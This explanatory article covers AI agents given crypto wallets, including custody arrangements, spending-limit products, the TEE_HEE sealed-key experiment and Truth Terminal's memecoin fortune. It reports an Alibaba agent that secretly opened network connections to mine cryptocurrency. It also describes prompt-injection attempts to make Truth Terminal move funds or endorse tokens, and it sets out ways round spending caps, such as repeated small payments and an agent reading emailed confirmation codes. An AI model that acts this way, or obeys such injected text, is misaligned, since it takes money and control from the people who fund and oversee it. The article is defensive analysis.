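# AI agents given crypto wallets and treasuries by their creators

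## What does it mean for an AI agent to have a crypto wallet?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose actions that software tools then carry out. It does this repeatedly and with little prompting. Since 2024, developers, investors and ordinary users have given agents cryptocurrency to spend, or permission to spend it from someone else's wallet. Some agents trade, some pay for data and computing, and a few became internet personalities whose followers bought tokens associated with them. How much an agent can do with the money, and who else can access it, depends on a few features of crypto that have no close match in ordinary banking.

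### Accounts, keys and tokens

A blockchain is a ledger with identical copies on many computers, which add to it under shared rules, so no single company can edit it. Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana are well-known examples. An account on a blockchain is an address, a long string of letters and digits, with a balance. Anyone can look up an Ethereum address and see that it holds, say, two ether (Ethereum's own currency), but the ledger doesn't include the name of the person behind it.

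A private key is the secret number that authorises payments out of an account. Software creates an account and its key together by picking a very large random number as the key and computing the account's address from it. Anyone can do this for free, without permission. Whoever has the key can move the funds. If Maria writes her key on a slip of paper and a burglar photographs it, the burglar can spend exactly what Maria can, and the ledger doesn't show which of them made a payment. A wallet is the account together with the key or keys that control it. Custody is the arrangement for who holds the key and who can block or reverse its use. When a customer leaves coins with an exchange, for example, the customer sees a balance on a screen, but the exchange holds the key.

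A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain, and anyone can create one. A student could create a billion units of a new token and offer them for sale the same evening.

A stablecoin is a token whose issuer tries to hold it at a fixed value in a currency, usually one US dollar, so a wallet with 50 units of the stablecoin USDC should still be worth about 50 dollars next month. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from an academic research initiative on cryptocurrency, that payment systems for agents run overwhelmingly on stablecoins, because agents need a unit with a predictable value and ether's price swings too much to provide one. But Circle and Tether, the companies that issue USDC and its main rival USDT, can freeze tokens in a holder's wallet, and do so at the request of sanctions authorities.

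A memecoin is a token with no claim on earnings, whose price depends on attention. Dogecoin, which began as a joke, is the classic example. In February 2025, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission said that people typically buy memecoins for entertainment and social interaction, that the coins have little or no use, and that their value comes mainly from sentiment and speculation (reported in Fintech and Digital Assets, *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities*, 2025). The chatbot Truth Terminal had the most famous early agent fortune, which consisted largely of memecoins.

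### Paper value and spendable money

Newspapers usually report the size of a token by its market capitalisation, which is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. Nobody holds that amount as money. If a friend buys one HomeworkCoin from the student for one cent, the billion coins have a market capitalisation of 10 million dollars, even though the friend paid only one cent.

Liquidity is how much of an asset people can sell without sharply lowering its price. Someone can sell a million dollars' worth of bitcoin within minutes at close to the market price, but not a million dollars' worth of HomeworkCoin. Small tokens commonly trade against a pool, a blockchain program that holds both the token and dollar stablecoins and trades with anyone. In the most common design, the pool sets its price so that the number of tokens it holds multiplied by the number of stablecoins it holds stays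 the same after every trade, ignoring fees.

Suppose the pool holds 1 million HomeworkCoins and 10,000 dollars. The price of a coin is the dollars divided by the coins, or one cent, and the product of the two amounts is 10 billion. The student has kept 100 million coins, which at one cent each are worth a million dollars on paper. She now sells them all to the pool, which then holds 101 million coins. To keep the product at 10 billion, the pool must keep about 99 dollars, so it pays her the other 9,901. The price falls to roughly a ten-thousandth of a cent, and the coin's market capitalisation falls from 10 million dollars to about 980.

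The example is extreme, since the student holds a hundred times as many coins as the pool does, but the larger any holding is relative to the money waiting to buy it, the less its paper value means. An agent described as a millionaire could hold a million dollars in stablecoins, or it could be in a position much closer to the student's, with coins that would sell for far less than their paper value.

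### Why crypto and not a bank account

The usual answer comes from Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase. On 30 August 2024, the trade news site PYMNTS reported, he announced what he called the company's first transaction between two AI agents and wrote: "AI agents cannot get bank accounts, but they can get crypto wallets." He repeated the argument in March 2026. As FinTech Weekly (2026) explained it, banks must check who their customers are, an agent cannot pass such a check, and a wallet needs no check because software generates it from a private key. Coinbase sells wallets for agents, so Armstrong has a commercial interest in this argument, but *The Agent Economy* (2026) makes the same argument in more detail. It argues that a bank requires a passport or a social security number, which an agent cannot obtain because it has no legal status, while anyone who generates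 a pair of keys can start transacting at once.

Crypto wallets also suit AI agents because software can use a blockchain directly. A payment is a short message signed with the wallet's key, and a program can write and send one at any hour without filling in a card form or reading a code off a phone. Toolkits soon made this easy. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, list several, including Coinbase's AgentKit, which gives an agent ready-made functions for managing a wallet. Very small payments also become practical. Allen and colleagues recall that earlier schemes for charging web readers a few cents per page failed because people found it tiresome to keep deciding whether a page was worth the price. A program can make that decision quickly, under a policy that its user sets once.

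Once the computers that keep a blockchain have accepted a transfer, nobody can undo it. This lets a seller deliver to an unknown piece of software without worrying that the buyer will take the payment back a week later, but it is a hazard for the person who funded the agent. Marino and Juels point out that a bank can often reverse a payment to the wrong recipient, and that this is impossible on a blockchain.

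Marino and Juels argue that the features that make crypto attractive also make it dangerous. No bank can halt a payment or freeze an account, and addresses carry no names, so a harmful agent with crypto could be hard to identify or stop. They concede that exchanges, where people turn crypto into ordinary money, can demand identification, and that stablecoin issuers can block funds. But they think a determined user or a capable agent could often get around both, for example by choosing exchanges with lax checks or passing coins through services that obscure where they came from.

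An AI agent cannot open a bank account in its own name, but this is a weaker argument for crypto than it seems. A person who chooses to fund an agent has the identity documents to open an account, and could give the agent access to it or to a card. Payment companies sell products for this, and Marino and Juels cite offerings from Visa, Mastercard and Stripe. Allen and colleagues conclude that automated payments do not require a blockchain. They ask the crypto industry to show by measurement that its payment systems serve agents better than centralised ones, which it has mostly not done.

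Crypto clearly removes the need for a third party's approval. In 2024, an experimenter could create a wallet for a chatbot in an afternoon without having to persuade a bank that it was a sensible idea. A bank account also offers no way to issue a coin associated with an agent, which is probably a large part of why the early experiments used crypto.

### What "having" a wallet amounts to

A language model only produces text, so in practice an AI agent has a crypto wallet when the software around the model can get payments the model chooses signed with the wallet's key. This access doesn't make the agent the legal owner of the funds, and others may also be able to spend them, since the agent's creator may well have kept a copy of the key.

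An agent's access to a wallet can also be limited. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) says that possession of a bare private key "equals unilateral control", and recommends instead giving agents delegated authority with spending caps, time limits, lists of approved recipients and a way for the user to revoke the permission. Commercial products have moved in that direction. Amazon's *Agents that transact* introduces a payments service in which a user must authorise the agent to use a wallet, then adds money by stablecoin or debit card. The service caps what the agent can spend in each session. Such an agent has a wallet in a much weaker sense than one whose program contains the key.

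A wallet lets an AI agent trade and pay automatically, without a person approving each step. It doesn't make the agent more intelligent, and the operator can still shut down the computer on which it runs. Allen and colleagues list as a misconception the claim, common among enthusiasts, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because it can earn, spend and so "survive" by itself. They seem right about nearly all agents with wallets, though some developers are trying to weaken the operator's control. Marino and Juels describe a partnership that lets people run agents on a decentralised network of sealed processors, where switching one off might be much harder.

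The practice covers cases in which a creator or user chooses to give an AI agent funds or the power to sign for them, with or without limits. The money can be the giver's own or come from strangers who bought a token. The practice does not include theft, because nobody chose to give the agent the money it stole. It also excludes a case from researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Marino and Juels, the researchers found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, that is, to earn coins with computing power. Roberts (2026), in a Fortune newsletter, reported the story with some caution, as something the team "is claiming". Even if every detail is right, nobody had given that agent a wallet or told it to earn anything.

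Ordinary trading bots don't count either, because they follow fixed rules, such as "sell if the price drops five per cent", and no language model chooses what to do. It can be hard to tell from outside whether an AI agent really controls a wallet. A company may advertise an AI trader that is really a bot with a chat window attached, or sell a token named after an agent while its staff hold every key.

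### How the practice began, and how large it is

In July 2024 an investor sent bitcoin to Truth Terminal, the first grant to an AI agent to draw wide notice. Over the following months buyers bid up tokens linked in some way to agents, and new ones appeared quickly on launchpads, services that let anyone create and sell such tokens. Prices peaked in January 2025 and then collapsed. The next wave was more businesslike. Coinbase announced its Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026, and PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes them as a quick way for any user to let an agent spend, earn and trade. Trust Wallet, Mesh, Stripe and Amazon's cloud division now sell similar products, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI*.

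The most careful count of the market is in *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which has since been revised with newer data. It counts 979 tokens linked to AI agents on 1 September 2026, with a combined market capitalisation of 16.03 billion dollars. That total does not measure the money agents held, and no one could have turned more than a fraction of it into dollars.

Most of the market value of the projects that Shen and colleagues could classify has little to do with agents' wallets. Infrastructure projects, such as the general-purpose blockchain NEAR and the AI network Bittensor, account for 75.9 per cent of it. The category closest to agents that manage money is "DeFAI agents", which covers automated trading and portfolio management. It comprises 185 projects with an average market capitalisation of 5.1 million dollars, or roughly 940 million in all, about six per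 cent of the classified total. That figure is the market value of the projects' tokens. Shen and colleagues don't total the funds that the agents manage.

The median token has a market capitalisation of 234,397 dollars, and 39.2 per cent of the tokens fall below 100,000, while ten projects hold 57.8 per cent of the total value. Shen and colleagues also followed a fixed group of 275 tokens from April 2025, after the worst of the crash. Seventeen months later the group had lost another 36.4 per cent of its value, falling from 18.05 to 11.48 billion dollars. Of the 275 tokens, 195 still traded, mostly at much lower prices.

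Counting tokens also leaves things out. Shen and colleagues excluded 216 tokens, together worth $497 million, that the price-tracking site CoinGecko lists only as AI memecoins, so their count may miss some agents whose wealth came from memecoins. They also found 441 projects with public code but no token. An agent with $200 in stablecoins and a spending cap, roughly what the 2026 products offer, adds nothing to a table of market capitalisations.

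By the same date, a public registry of agent identities had 530,266 entries across 16 blockchains. An entry is not evidence that a working agent exists, let alone one with money, because anyone can register as many agents as they like. On one network, Avalanche, 54 addresses had made an average of 33.5 registrations each.

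## How does a language model send money, and who else can use the keys?

Because a language model only produces text, other software has to turn its choices into signed payments, and the people who run that software can often spend the money too. ElizaOS, a framework of ready-made code for building agents, is a good example because it is open-source and several of the best-known trading agents of 2024 ran on it. In *Eliza*, Gao, Walters and colleagues (2025) explain the design, which they built with cryptocurrency in mind.

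### One payment through ElizaOS

Suppose Ana runs an ElizaOS agent on Discord. She has put 2 SOL, the Solana blockchain's own currency, into its wallet and installed the plugin that lets it trade on Solana. She types, "Buy half a SOL's worth of HomeworkCoin."

Before the message reaches the model, small programs called Providers collect facts and write them into the prompt. One looks up which tokens the wallet holds and their value in dollars, and the model receives this information only as a few lines of text. Another part of the plugin fetches prices and calculates how much to buy at low, medium or high conviction. The prompt also contains the recent conversation and material from the agent's character file, where Ana has described its personality and way of speaking.

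The model then picks an Action, a task that the agent's software can carry out. The Solana plugin offers six, including swapping one token for another and transferring tokens to another address. To swap tokens, the model writes the Action's name, EXECUTE_SWAP, and details such as the token and the amount. Each Action also has synonyms, such as TRADE_TOKENS, so a slightly different wording still triggers the right code.

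Ordinary code then carries out the transaction. In Gao and colleagues' published example, the code looks up a trust score for the swap and stops if the score is below a minimum. Otherwise the plugin builds the transaction, signs it with the wallet's private key and sends it to a computer on the Solana network. The settings include a slippage tolerance, which is how far the price may worsen before the trade fails. The key stays inside the software and never enters the prompt, but *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model still decides when to call the plugin and that an outsider can deceive the model.

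After the trade, programs called Evaluators review the conversation and store details that seem useful, such as Ana's liking for HomeworkCoin. Providers can add these memories to later prompts, so a remark may affect a payment made days later.

An agent built with ElizaOS does not necessarily trade. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, note that the core software has no trading function. Developers add one by choosing from a registry of more than 90 plugins, many of which do unrelated things, such as generating images or reading PDF files. The framework's code is public, but the list of plugins in a given agent is not. The ledger shows signed trades, but not whether the software or a person started them.

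Gao and colleagues warn that money may depend on an Action and urge developers to build validation and error handling into each one. The quality of those checks therefore depends on whoever writes the plugin. Under their design principle "Roughness is better", they prefer a simple but slightly incomplete program to a complete one that is hard to maintain, because they have few engineers. This is sensible for most young software but risky for code that signs irreversible payments.

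### Planners, workers and a wallet that belongs to an NFT

Virtuals Protocol, a launchpad on the Base blockchain, has its own decision-making software, called GAME (Generative Autonomous Multimodal Entities). According to Yu and colleagues, a planner in GAME chooses among specialised workers, and the chosen worker runs a series of functions, which can include blockchain transactions. For example, if a developer has told an agent to keep a fifth of its money in stablecoins, the planner might detect that the share has dropped and assign a trading worker to check the balance, get a price and make the swap. In ElizaOS, the model answers a message by choosing from a list of Actions.

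GAME's two levels probably suit an agent that has to pursue a goal over many steps. But the two frameworks handle spending in much the same way. In both, the developer chooses which trading plugins to install, and ordinary code signs the transaction.

For each agent, Virtuals creates an NFT (a non-fungible token, which is one of a kind) that has its own account under a technical standard called ERC-6551. The NFT is both the agent's identity on the blockchain and the address of its wallet. Whoever owns the NFT can normally use the account, so if the NFT is transferred, control of the money goes with it and nobody has to pass on a key. But the NFT's owner is itself a blockchain account with its own private key, so an outsider has to find out who has that key to learn who controls the agent's money.

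### Five ways to hold the key

The table lists five custody arrangements, ordered from least to most agent control. Nobody can reverse a completed payment under any of them, so "recover" here means regaining control of money that is still in the wallet. Under any arrangement, the issuer of a stablecoin can also freeze coins held in the wallet.

| Arrangement | Who can move the money | Who can block a payment | Who can recover what is left | What breaks it |
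|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person signs after reading the agent's proposal | That person | That person, by not signing | That person, while they still have the key | Signing without checking; losing the key |
| Several people must approve | Enough of the approvers acting together | Enough approvers refusing | Enough of the approvers acting together | Collusion; approval out of habit; too many lost keys |
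| The agent signs within spending limits | The agent, up to the limits; the owner | The owner; the wallet company | The owner, through their login | Loose limits; a stolen login; a failure at the company |
| The agent's server holds an unrestricted key | The agent; the server's operator; anyone who copies the key | The operator, by stopping the agent, but not a thief with a copy | Anyone with the key, if they act before a thief does | A leaked key; a deceived model; a dishonest operator |
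| A sealed processor holds a key that the creator cannot read | Only the program inside | Whoever can switch off the machine | Nobody, unless the program releases the key | A hardware flaw; a bug in the program; loss of the machine |

TrueNorth, an advice service in the sample that Yu and colleagues examined, uses the first arrangement. It suggests trades and can carry them out through the user's own wallet once the user approves. This protects users as long as they check the transaction they are signing, not just the agent's description of it. Users who get forty suggestions a day may approve them without checking, though they would probably look closely at one a week.

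When several people must approve a payment, they usually use a multi-signature wallet, a blockchain program that pays out only when, say, three of five named keys have signed. An agent can draft the payments without holding a key. Companies sell similar controls as a service. Ripple's *Manage policies via the console* explains how customers of its custody product set limits and approval rules for outgoing transfers. The service rejects a transfer if no limit rule covers the asset. But some operations skip these checks, including some signing actions and transfers made with a passkey (a login credential stored on a device). A customer who uses these rules to restrict an agent needs to know which operations they cover.

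The easiest arrangement to set up is an unrestricted key on a server, which lets the agent spend everything in the wallet without asking anyone. Phala, a company that sells sealed-processor software, points out that the person who runs the server can do the same. Even an honest operator can't easily fix this, because someone who has seen a key can't prove that no copy remains.

If an agent's key is sealed, nobody else can spend the money, but the agent has no more freedom to spend it than it would with an ordinary key on a server.

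### How limits work outside the model

A developer can write "never spend more than 100 dollars" into an agent's prompt, but the model may misinterpret the instruction, lose track of it in a long conversation or follow a stranger's argument for ignoring it. Here, a "spending limit" means a cap that separate software enforces by checking each payment before signing it.

Coinbase launched AgentKit on 8 November 2024. *Introducing AgentKit* (Coinbase, 2024) describes it as a toolkit that works with any model and handles everything from basic transactions to complex interactions with blockchain programs. In May 2025 Coinbase added a new kind of wallet for developers. According to *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* (Cohler, Nickerson and Kim, 2025), the key is readable only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor, in Amazon's data centres. The developer's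 program never has the key. It sends a signing request with its login credentials, and the TEE checks the request against the developer's rules before signing.

Each rule names an operation, such as sending a transaction, sets conditions on it and either accepts or rejects requests that meet them. According to Coinbase, the software checks the rules in order before it signs anything, and rejects a request that matches none of them. A rule applies only to the operation it names, so a rule on sending transactions does not cover signing messages, even though a signed message can also authorise a payment.

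Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies* gives an example with two rules. One accepts any payment of up to 1 ether, and the other accepts payments of up to 2 ether to addresses on an approved list. If the agent tries to send 1.5 ether to a stranger, the software refuses because the amount is too large for the first rule and the address is not on the list for the second. The same payment to an approved address goes through. The rules check only the amount and the address, so the software would refuse the first payment even if the stranger had persuaded the model to make it.

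The example also lacks a cap on total spending, so a stranger who has deceived the agent can ask for 1 ether twenty times, and each payment will satisfy the first rule. In *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Reppel and Nickerson (2026) write that Coinbase's Agentic Wallets limit spending both per transaction and per session, and that the key never appears in the agent's prompt.

Agentic Wallets do less than AgentKit. Coinbase recommends AgentKit for agents that need to create blockchain programs or call arbitrary ones, and Agentic Wallets for ordinary wallet tasks and automated payments. Because Agentic Wallets are more limited, it is fairly clear what each operation can cost, which makes them easier to protect with a dollar cap.

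Coinbase also has some power over these wallets. Reppel and Nickerson call them "non-custodial" and say that they give users "true self-custody", which is fair if custody means only the ability to read the key. Coinbase says it can't read the key and spend the money itself, but it checks every transfer made through the service against the US government's sanctions lists and blocks those that fail before they reach the blockchain. This is probably a benefit for most users. It also means that Armstrong's argument about agents and bank accounts applies only partly to his company's own product, because a third party can still block the agent's payments.

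Circle, the issuer of USDC, requires customers of its agent wallets to cap spending per transaction, per day, per week and per month. Circle warns that these caps don't restrict which blockchain programs an agent can use, and recommends combining them with a list of approved programs. The caps apply only to Circle's dollar and euro stablecoins, so any other tokens the agent holds need separate protection. Before a swap, an agent often has to give another program permission to take tokens from its wallet, which is called an approval. Circle counts the full approved amount towards the caps, so if the agent approves 500 dollars for a 20-dollar trade, all 500 count.

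The obvious way around a limit is to change it. Circle emails a one-time code to confirm any change, and users of Coinbase's Agentic Wallets log in with an emailed code. These codes offer little protection if the agent can read the mailbox, and people do connect assistants to their email. Cohler and colleagues say that Coinbase's rules hold even if someone steals the developer's credentials. But developers also manage the rules through Coinbase's programming interface, so the protection works only if the stolen credentials don't include the right to edit the rules.

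Even with perfect enforcement, an agent capped at 50 dollars a day can waste 1,500 dollars in a month. Limits do reduce the cost of a mistake, which is why other companies now sell them too. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, has announced wallets in which the account owner caps what each agent can spend. The wallet company MetaMask also promises compensation. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, the company covers losses of up to 10,000 dollars on transactions that its checks classify as safe, subject to conditions. The blockchain payment isn't reversed, but the user can claim the money from MetaMask.

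### A key that the creator cannot read

Coinbase's TEE hides the key from the developer, but the developer can still tell it what to sign. The same hardware can also prevent the creator from controlling the wallet if the whole agent program runs inside the TEE, creates its own key there and accepts no outside instructions about spending.

In October 2024, a group from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport, a project at the blockchain research company Flashbots, tried to give an agent called TEE_HEE sole control of its credentials. TEE_HEE had an account on X (formerly Twitter) and an Ethereum wallet. The group complained that nobody could tell whether an AI really controlled accounts such as Truth Terminal's, because the humans behind them also had the passwords. As they explain in Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, they wanted strangers to be able to check that only the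 agent held its credentials.

The program created its wallet by generating a key inside the TEE and never sent the key out. No human had ever seen it, and no company could restore access if it was lost.

The X account took much more work, because it already existed and its human owners knew the password. The program opened a web browser inside the TEE and logged in to an email account that had no recovery options. It changed the email password to one it had generated, then did the same on X. It also switched the X account to the new email address, removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all open sessions. After that, the humans could not get back in. The program posted a message every 30 minutes.

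The group designed the program to reveal the account credentials to the human administrator seven days after launch. The administrator could then take the account back or hand it to another agent. Nous Research mention no such release for the Ethereum key. Without one, and without a copy that another TEE could open, nobody could reach anything left in the wallet once the machine stopped for good. Marlin's *X Account encumbrance with Twitter Agent Service* describes a system that gives users no way to access or recover an X account after they hand it over.

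A sealed key keeps the creator from spending the agent's money, but it doesn't keep the agent running. TEE_HEE ran on a single machine, and its creators said they could "simply pull the power plug". Allen and colleagues credit TEEs with preventing tampering and keeping data confidential, but they associate staying available under attack with blockchains, which run on many computers at once.

### What an attestation proves

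An outsider cannot look inside a TEE, so the processor issues an attestation, a signed statement about the program it has loaded. The statement contains a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the software, which changes if anyone alters the software. The signature traces back to a key belonging to the chip's manufacturer, which is Intel in TEE_HEE's case. The program can also add a short text, often a public key. TEE_HEE added the name of its X account, and the processor issued the attestation just after the program had reset the account's password.

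Phala, whose software TEE_HEE ran on, explains how to check the result. The outsider first confirms that the signature comes from genuine hardware. They then start the published operating system themselves, with the same settings, and compare its fingerprint with the one in the attestation. They search that system for hidden ways in, then check that it loads the published agent program and nothing else. If everything matches, they know which program took over the account, and that its code doesn't let the creators control it before the seven days are up.

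This is strong evidence, but it depends on nobody having broken Intel's hardware. At the time, Phala also could not yet rebuild its operating system exactly from the source code, so an outsider could inspect the finished system but not confirm that the published code had produced it. The team could not publish the file that named the agent program because it contained passwords for outside services. Phala instead used a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement about a file is true without revealing the file. The proof showed that the file matched the attestation and named the right program, but the rest of the file stayed hidden, including any settings passed to the program when it started.

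The largest gap was that the language model ran outside the TEE. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to various models, and Nous Research acknowledge that they trusted OpenRouter to process them faithfully. An attestation could show that the program posted whatever came back, but not that the reply came from the named model or was unaltered. If TEE_HEE had traded with its wallet, anyone able to change those replies could have influenced the trades without access to the key.

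Allen and colleagues describe a similar limit for data. Trusted hardware can show that a program fetched a price from a particular website, but not that the price was right. An attestation also doesn't show that the program is any good, or that people had no influence on its decisions. *The MEV Letter*, a weekly digest from Flashbots, described TEE_HEE as "fully autonomous". But people had written its program and decided how often it would post, so the attestation supported only the narrower claim that nobody could interfere after launch.

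According to Phala's timeline, TEE_HEE started at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time on 29 October 2024, and by 4:45 someone had created a memecoin called TEE, whose value on paper soon reached $45 million. Phala claimed that the attestation made it easy to verify that the token had no link to the agent. At most, the attestation could show that the agent's program had not created the token. It could not show what anyone, including TEE_HEE's creators, had done on an ordinary computer. The creators denied any affiliation with a token, and nothing in Phala's account contradicts them, but buyers had to take their word for it.

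## How did Truth Terminal get its money, and who controlled it?

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X, became widely known in October 2024 as the first AI millionaire. Its money came from one investor's grant and from memecoins that strangers sent it. Its creator said publicly that he controlled its wallets, but outsiders couldn't verify who ran its X account.

### The chatbot and its training

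In March 2024, Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, launched a website called Infinite Backrooms, where two copies of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus talked to each other endlessly. According to Blake Dodge's *Slop World*, Ayrey steered one copy towards subjects such as consciousness and had the other pretend to be a computer. In one of about 9,000 conversations, they made up a religion about "goatse", an obscene photograph that people once posted on internet forums to shock each other. Ayrey then wrote a tongue-in-cheek research paper about the religion with Claude's help.

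He used this material to fine-tune Llama 70b, a model anyone can download, by training it further on text he selected. Accounts differ on what he selected. In *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar describes it as Ayrey's own conversations with Claude. *Truth Terminal: A reconstruction of events*, a timeline, lists about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations plus the paper. Ayrey put the total at perhaps 500 megabytes in CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

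Truth Terminal's personality was partly an accident. Ayrey told Dodge that he had wanted a copy of himself, but a coding mistake filled the training data with moments when Claude had refused his requests. The resulting personality was crude, funny and desperate for attention.

On 17 June 2024 Ayrey connected the model to an X account. The model wrote in a simulated command line, and when it typed the posting command followed by some text, ordinary software published the text. The setup resembles ElizaOS's, but the command in the timeline's example could only publish a post.

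### The Andreessen grant

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was among the account's first few dozen followers. In July 2024 Truth Terminal posted that the two were discussing whether he would buy it and set it free. Andreessen asked whether a grant would do instead. According to Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become*, the chatbot replied with a list: a better processor, 10,000 to 15,000 dollars for fine-tuning, 20,000 to 30,000 for "financial security", and something for its creator. Andreessen sent 0.866 bitcoin, then worth about 50,000 dollars.

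According to the reconstruction, the money was in Ayrey's own crypto wallet. Ettinger couldn't tell whether the chatbot had access to the wallet, but found that whoever had access soon moved most of the money through a series of other wallets.

In *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, the Argentine news site MDZ reports that the model made up an address when Andreessen asked for one, and that bitcoin sent there would have been lost for good. According to MDZ, Ayrey quickly created a real wallet, corrected the post and gave the chatbot's software access to the wallet. The model's first expense was 1,000 dollars, paid to Ayrey for an image-generation service. If MDZ is right, the model chose to make this payment, though the money went to the man who ran it. The other accounts of the grant don't mention the invented address or the payment, so both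 details need confirmation.

### How GOAT began

For the next three months the chatbot mostly posted jokes, and the reconstruction found one post about launching a token. At 10:11 p.m. on 10 October, Truth Terminal posted about a fictional species called Goatseus Maximus. By 11:17 p.m. an X user had linked it to a new memecoin of that name, with the ticker GOAT. Ayrey asked the chatbot at 1:16 a.m. whether it endorsed the coin, and it said yes twelve minutes later.

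The chatbot didn't create GOAT; *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) credits "an anonymous developer". Andreessen denied any connection to the coin. Lazar notes that Ayrey had signalled in August that he intended to do something similar, but the developer has not been identified.

Another X user asked Truth Terminal for a Solana blockchain address, and its account posted one. MDZ reports that Ayrey created this wallet too, and gave the chatbot no access to it. Strangers began sending coins to it. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the blockchain data company Arkham, counted 1.93 million GOAT in the wallet on 15 October, worth about 635,000 dollars, and some 21,000 dollars in other memecoins. On 20 October GOAT reached 52 cents. At that price the wallet's GOAT was worth just over a million dollars, hence the label "first AI millionaire".

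### How attention became money

When Truth Terminal endorsed a coin, more people bought it and the price rose. On 21 October, for example, it briefly endorsed a coin called Russell, and the price went up 30 per cent within hours, according to the reconstruction. Coin creators therefore had a reason to send some of their coins to the wallet, hoping a mention would raise the value of those they had kept.

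The gift cost them next to nothing. If the student who created a billion HomeworkCoins and sold one to a friend for a cent sent 10 million of them to Truth Terminal, its wallet would be worth 100,000 dollars more on paper. But if its keeper sold them to the pool described earlier, which holds a million coins and 10,000 dollars, the pool would pay about 9,090 dollars, and the price would fall by more than 99 per cent. The student would lose only coins that she made for free, and she might gain a great deal from one post by Truth Terminal.

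Sending a coin to Truth Terminal's wallet could publicize the coin even if Truth Terminal never posted about it. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard, because people who looked it up out of curiosity saw the new coin's name listed beside GOAT. Within two weeks of GOAT's launch, the wallet held more than 300 kinds of token, most of them with no real value.

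SCOOP is an extreme case. Fans searching the Backrooms logs found a passage, generated by one of the models, that outlined a memecoin and included a request for half the supply. Somebody created the coin and sent that share to Truth Terminal's wallet. On paper, the holding was worth over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day. Both figures were several times the value of the wallet's GOAT, but half of a new coin's supply is nearly impossible to sell.

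Some people tried to make Truth Terminal transfer its funds by using prompt injection, which means sending an AI agent text that it wrongly treats as an instruction. Lazar calls this pointless, since the chatbot "can only act through Ayrey". Prompt injection worked better for getting endorsements. Dodge reports that Truth Terminal once posted about a token after an account threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually added a filter that reduced the chatbot's exposure to crypto accounts.

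Ayrey's own posts had become valuable too. In October 2024 a hacker took over his X account. Ayrey later described the hacker to Dodge as a man in Australia who was "rugging" people, which means getting them to buy a token and then selling his own holdings, and who gambled the money away in online casinos. Someone who controls an account that buyers trust can commit this kind of fraud without access to the wallet.

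### Who chose the posts and held the keys

Ayrey said that the chatbot wrote its posts without his intervention, according to IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, an entry in a crypto encyclopedia. But Lazar reports that Ayrey filtered out racist posts and chose which messages the chatbot replied to. Ettinger adds that Ayrey had the account's log-in details, watched it in real time and said he had deleted two posts. Ayrey also told Dodge that he didn't let it post some material.

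In the CIP interview, Ayrey said of the process, "I select branches". A person can ask a language model for several continuations of a text, keep one, and ask for several more from there. If one of five drafts praises a coin, the person who picks it has made part of the decision, even though the model wrote every word. Ayrey may have worked this way only some of the time, and nothing in these accounts shows that he steered the GOAT endorsement. He did stand to gain from it. On 21 October he disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, which he said he had received as gifts and never traded. Four days later they were worth over $800,000. He wrote that trading on his inside knowledge would go against his integrity.

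Ayrey wrote that month that Truth Terminal's wallet was "managed by me". He said he would transfer it to "a legal entity (trust or similar)" and leave the holdings alone until there was a transparent way to make decisions about them. Blockworks describes Truth Terminal as unable to sign transactions. Ettinger reports that Ayrey talked of letting the chatbot see its balance and act on it, but Ayrey also called the ability to transact "the least interesting part of what's going on here".

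The fortune was in Truth Terminal's Solana wallet, but the model did not "have" that wallet in the sense used so far, because no software signed payments that the model chose. It may have had the bitcoin wallet for a time, if MDZ is right. The chatbot had no way to give Ayrey its memecoin money, though Dodge writes that it repeatedly offered him all of it.

### The Fartcoin sale and the foundation

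By January 2025 the largest sums involved Fartcoin, another memecoin inspired by Truth Terminal's posts, which reached a market capitalisation of 2.4 billion dollars that month. To avoid pushing the price down, Ayrey and a finance committee accepted an anonymous offer for an over-the-counter sale, a private deal with one buyer. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) dates the sale to 21 January and reports that the buyer agreed not to sell in a way that would affect market prices.

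The deal covered 15 million Fartcoin, according to Vasileva in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*. At the price she gives for 23 January, $1.45, the coins would have been worth about $21.8 million on the market. Jacob (2025), in *FARTCOIN Crashes After $25M Sell-Off, Trust in Terminal of Truths Shaken*, puts the sale at $25 million and blames it for a sharp fall in the price. It isn't clear what the buyer paid, and a buyer who promises to hold the coins has good reason to ask for a discount. Still, the deal, which people negotiated and approved, is the best evidence that a large part of Truth Terminal's wealth turned into money that someone could spend.

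They spent some of the proceeds on GOAT. Vasileva puts the January holding at around 0.5 per cent of all GOAT. The 1.93 million coins held in October were about 0.2 per cent of the total, judging by the price and market capitalisation Lazar reports.

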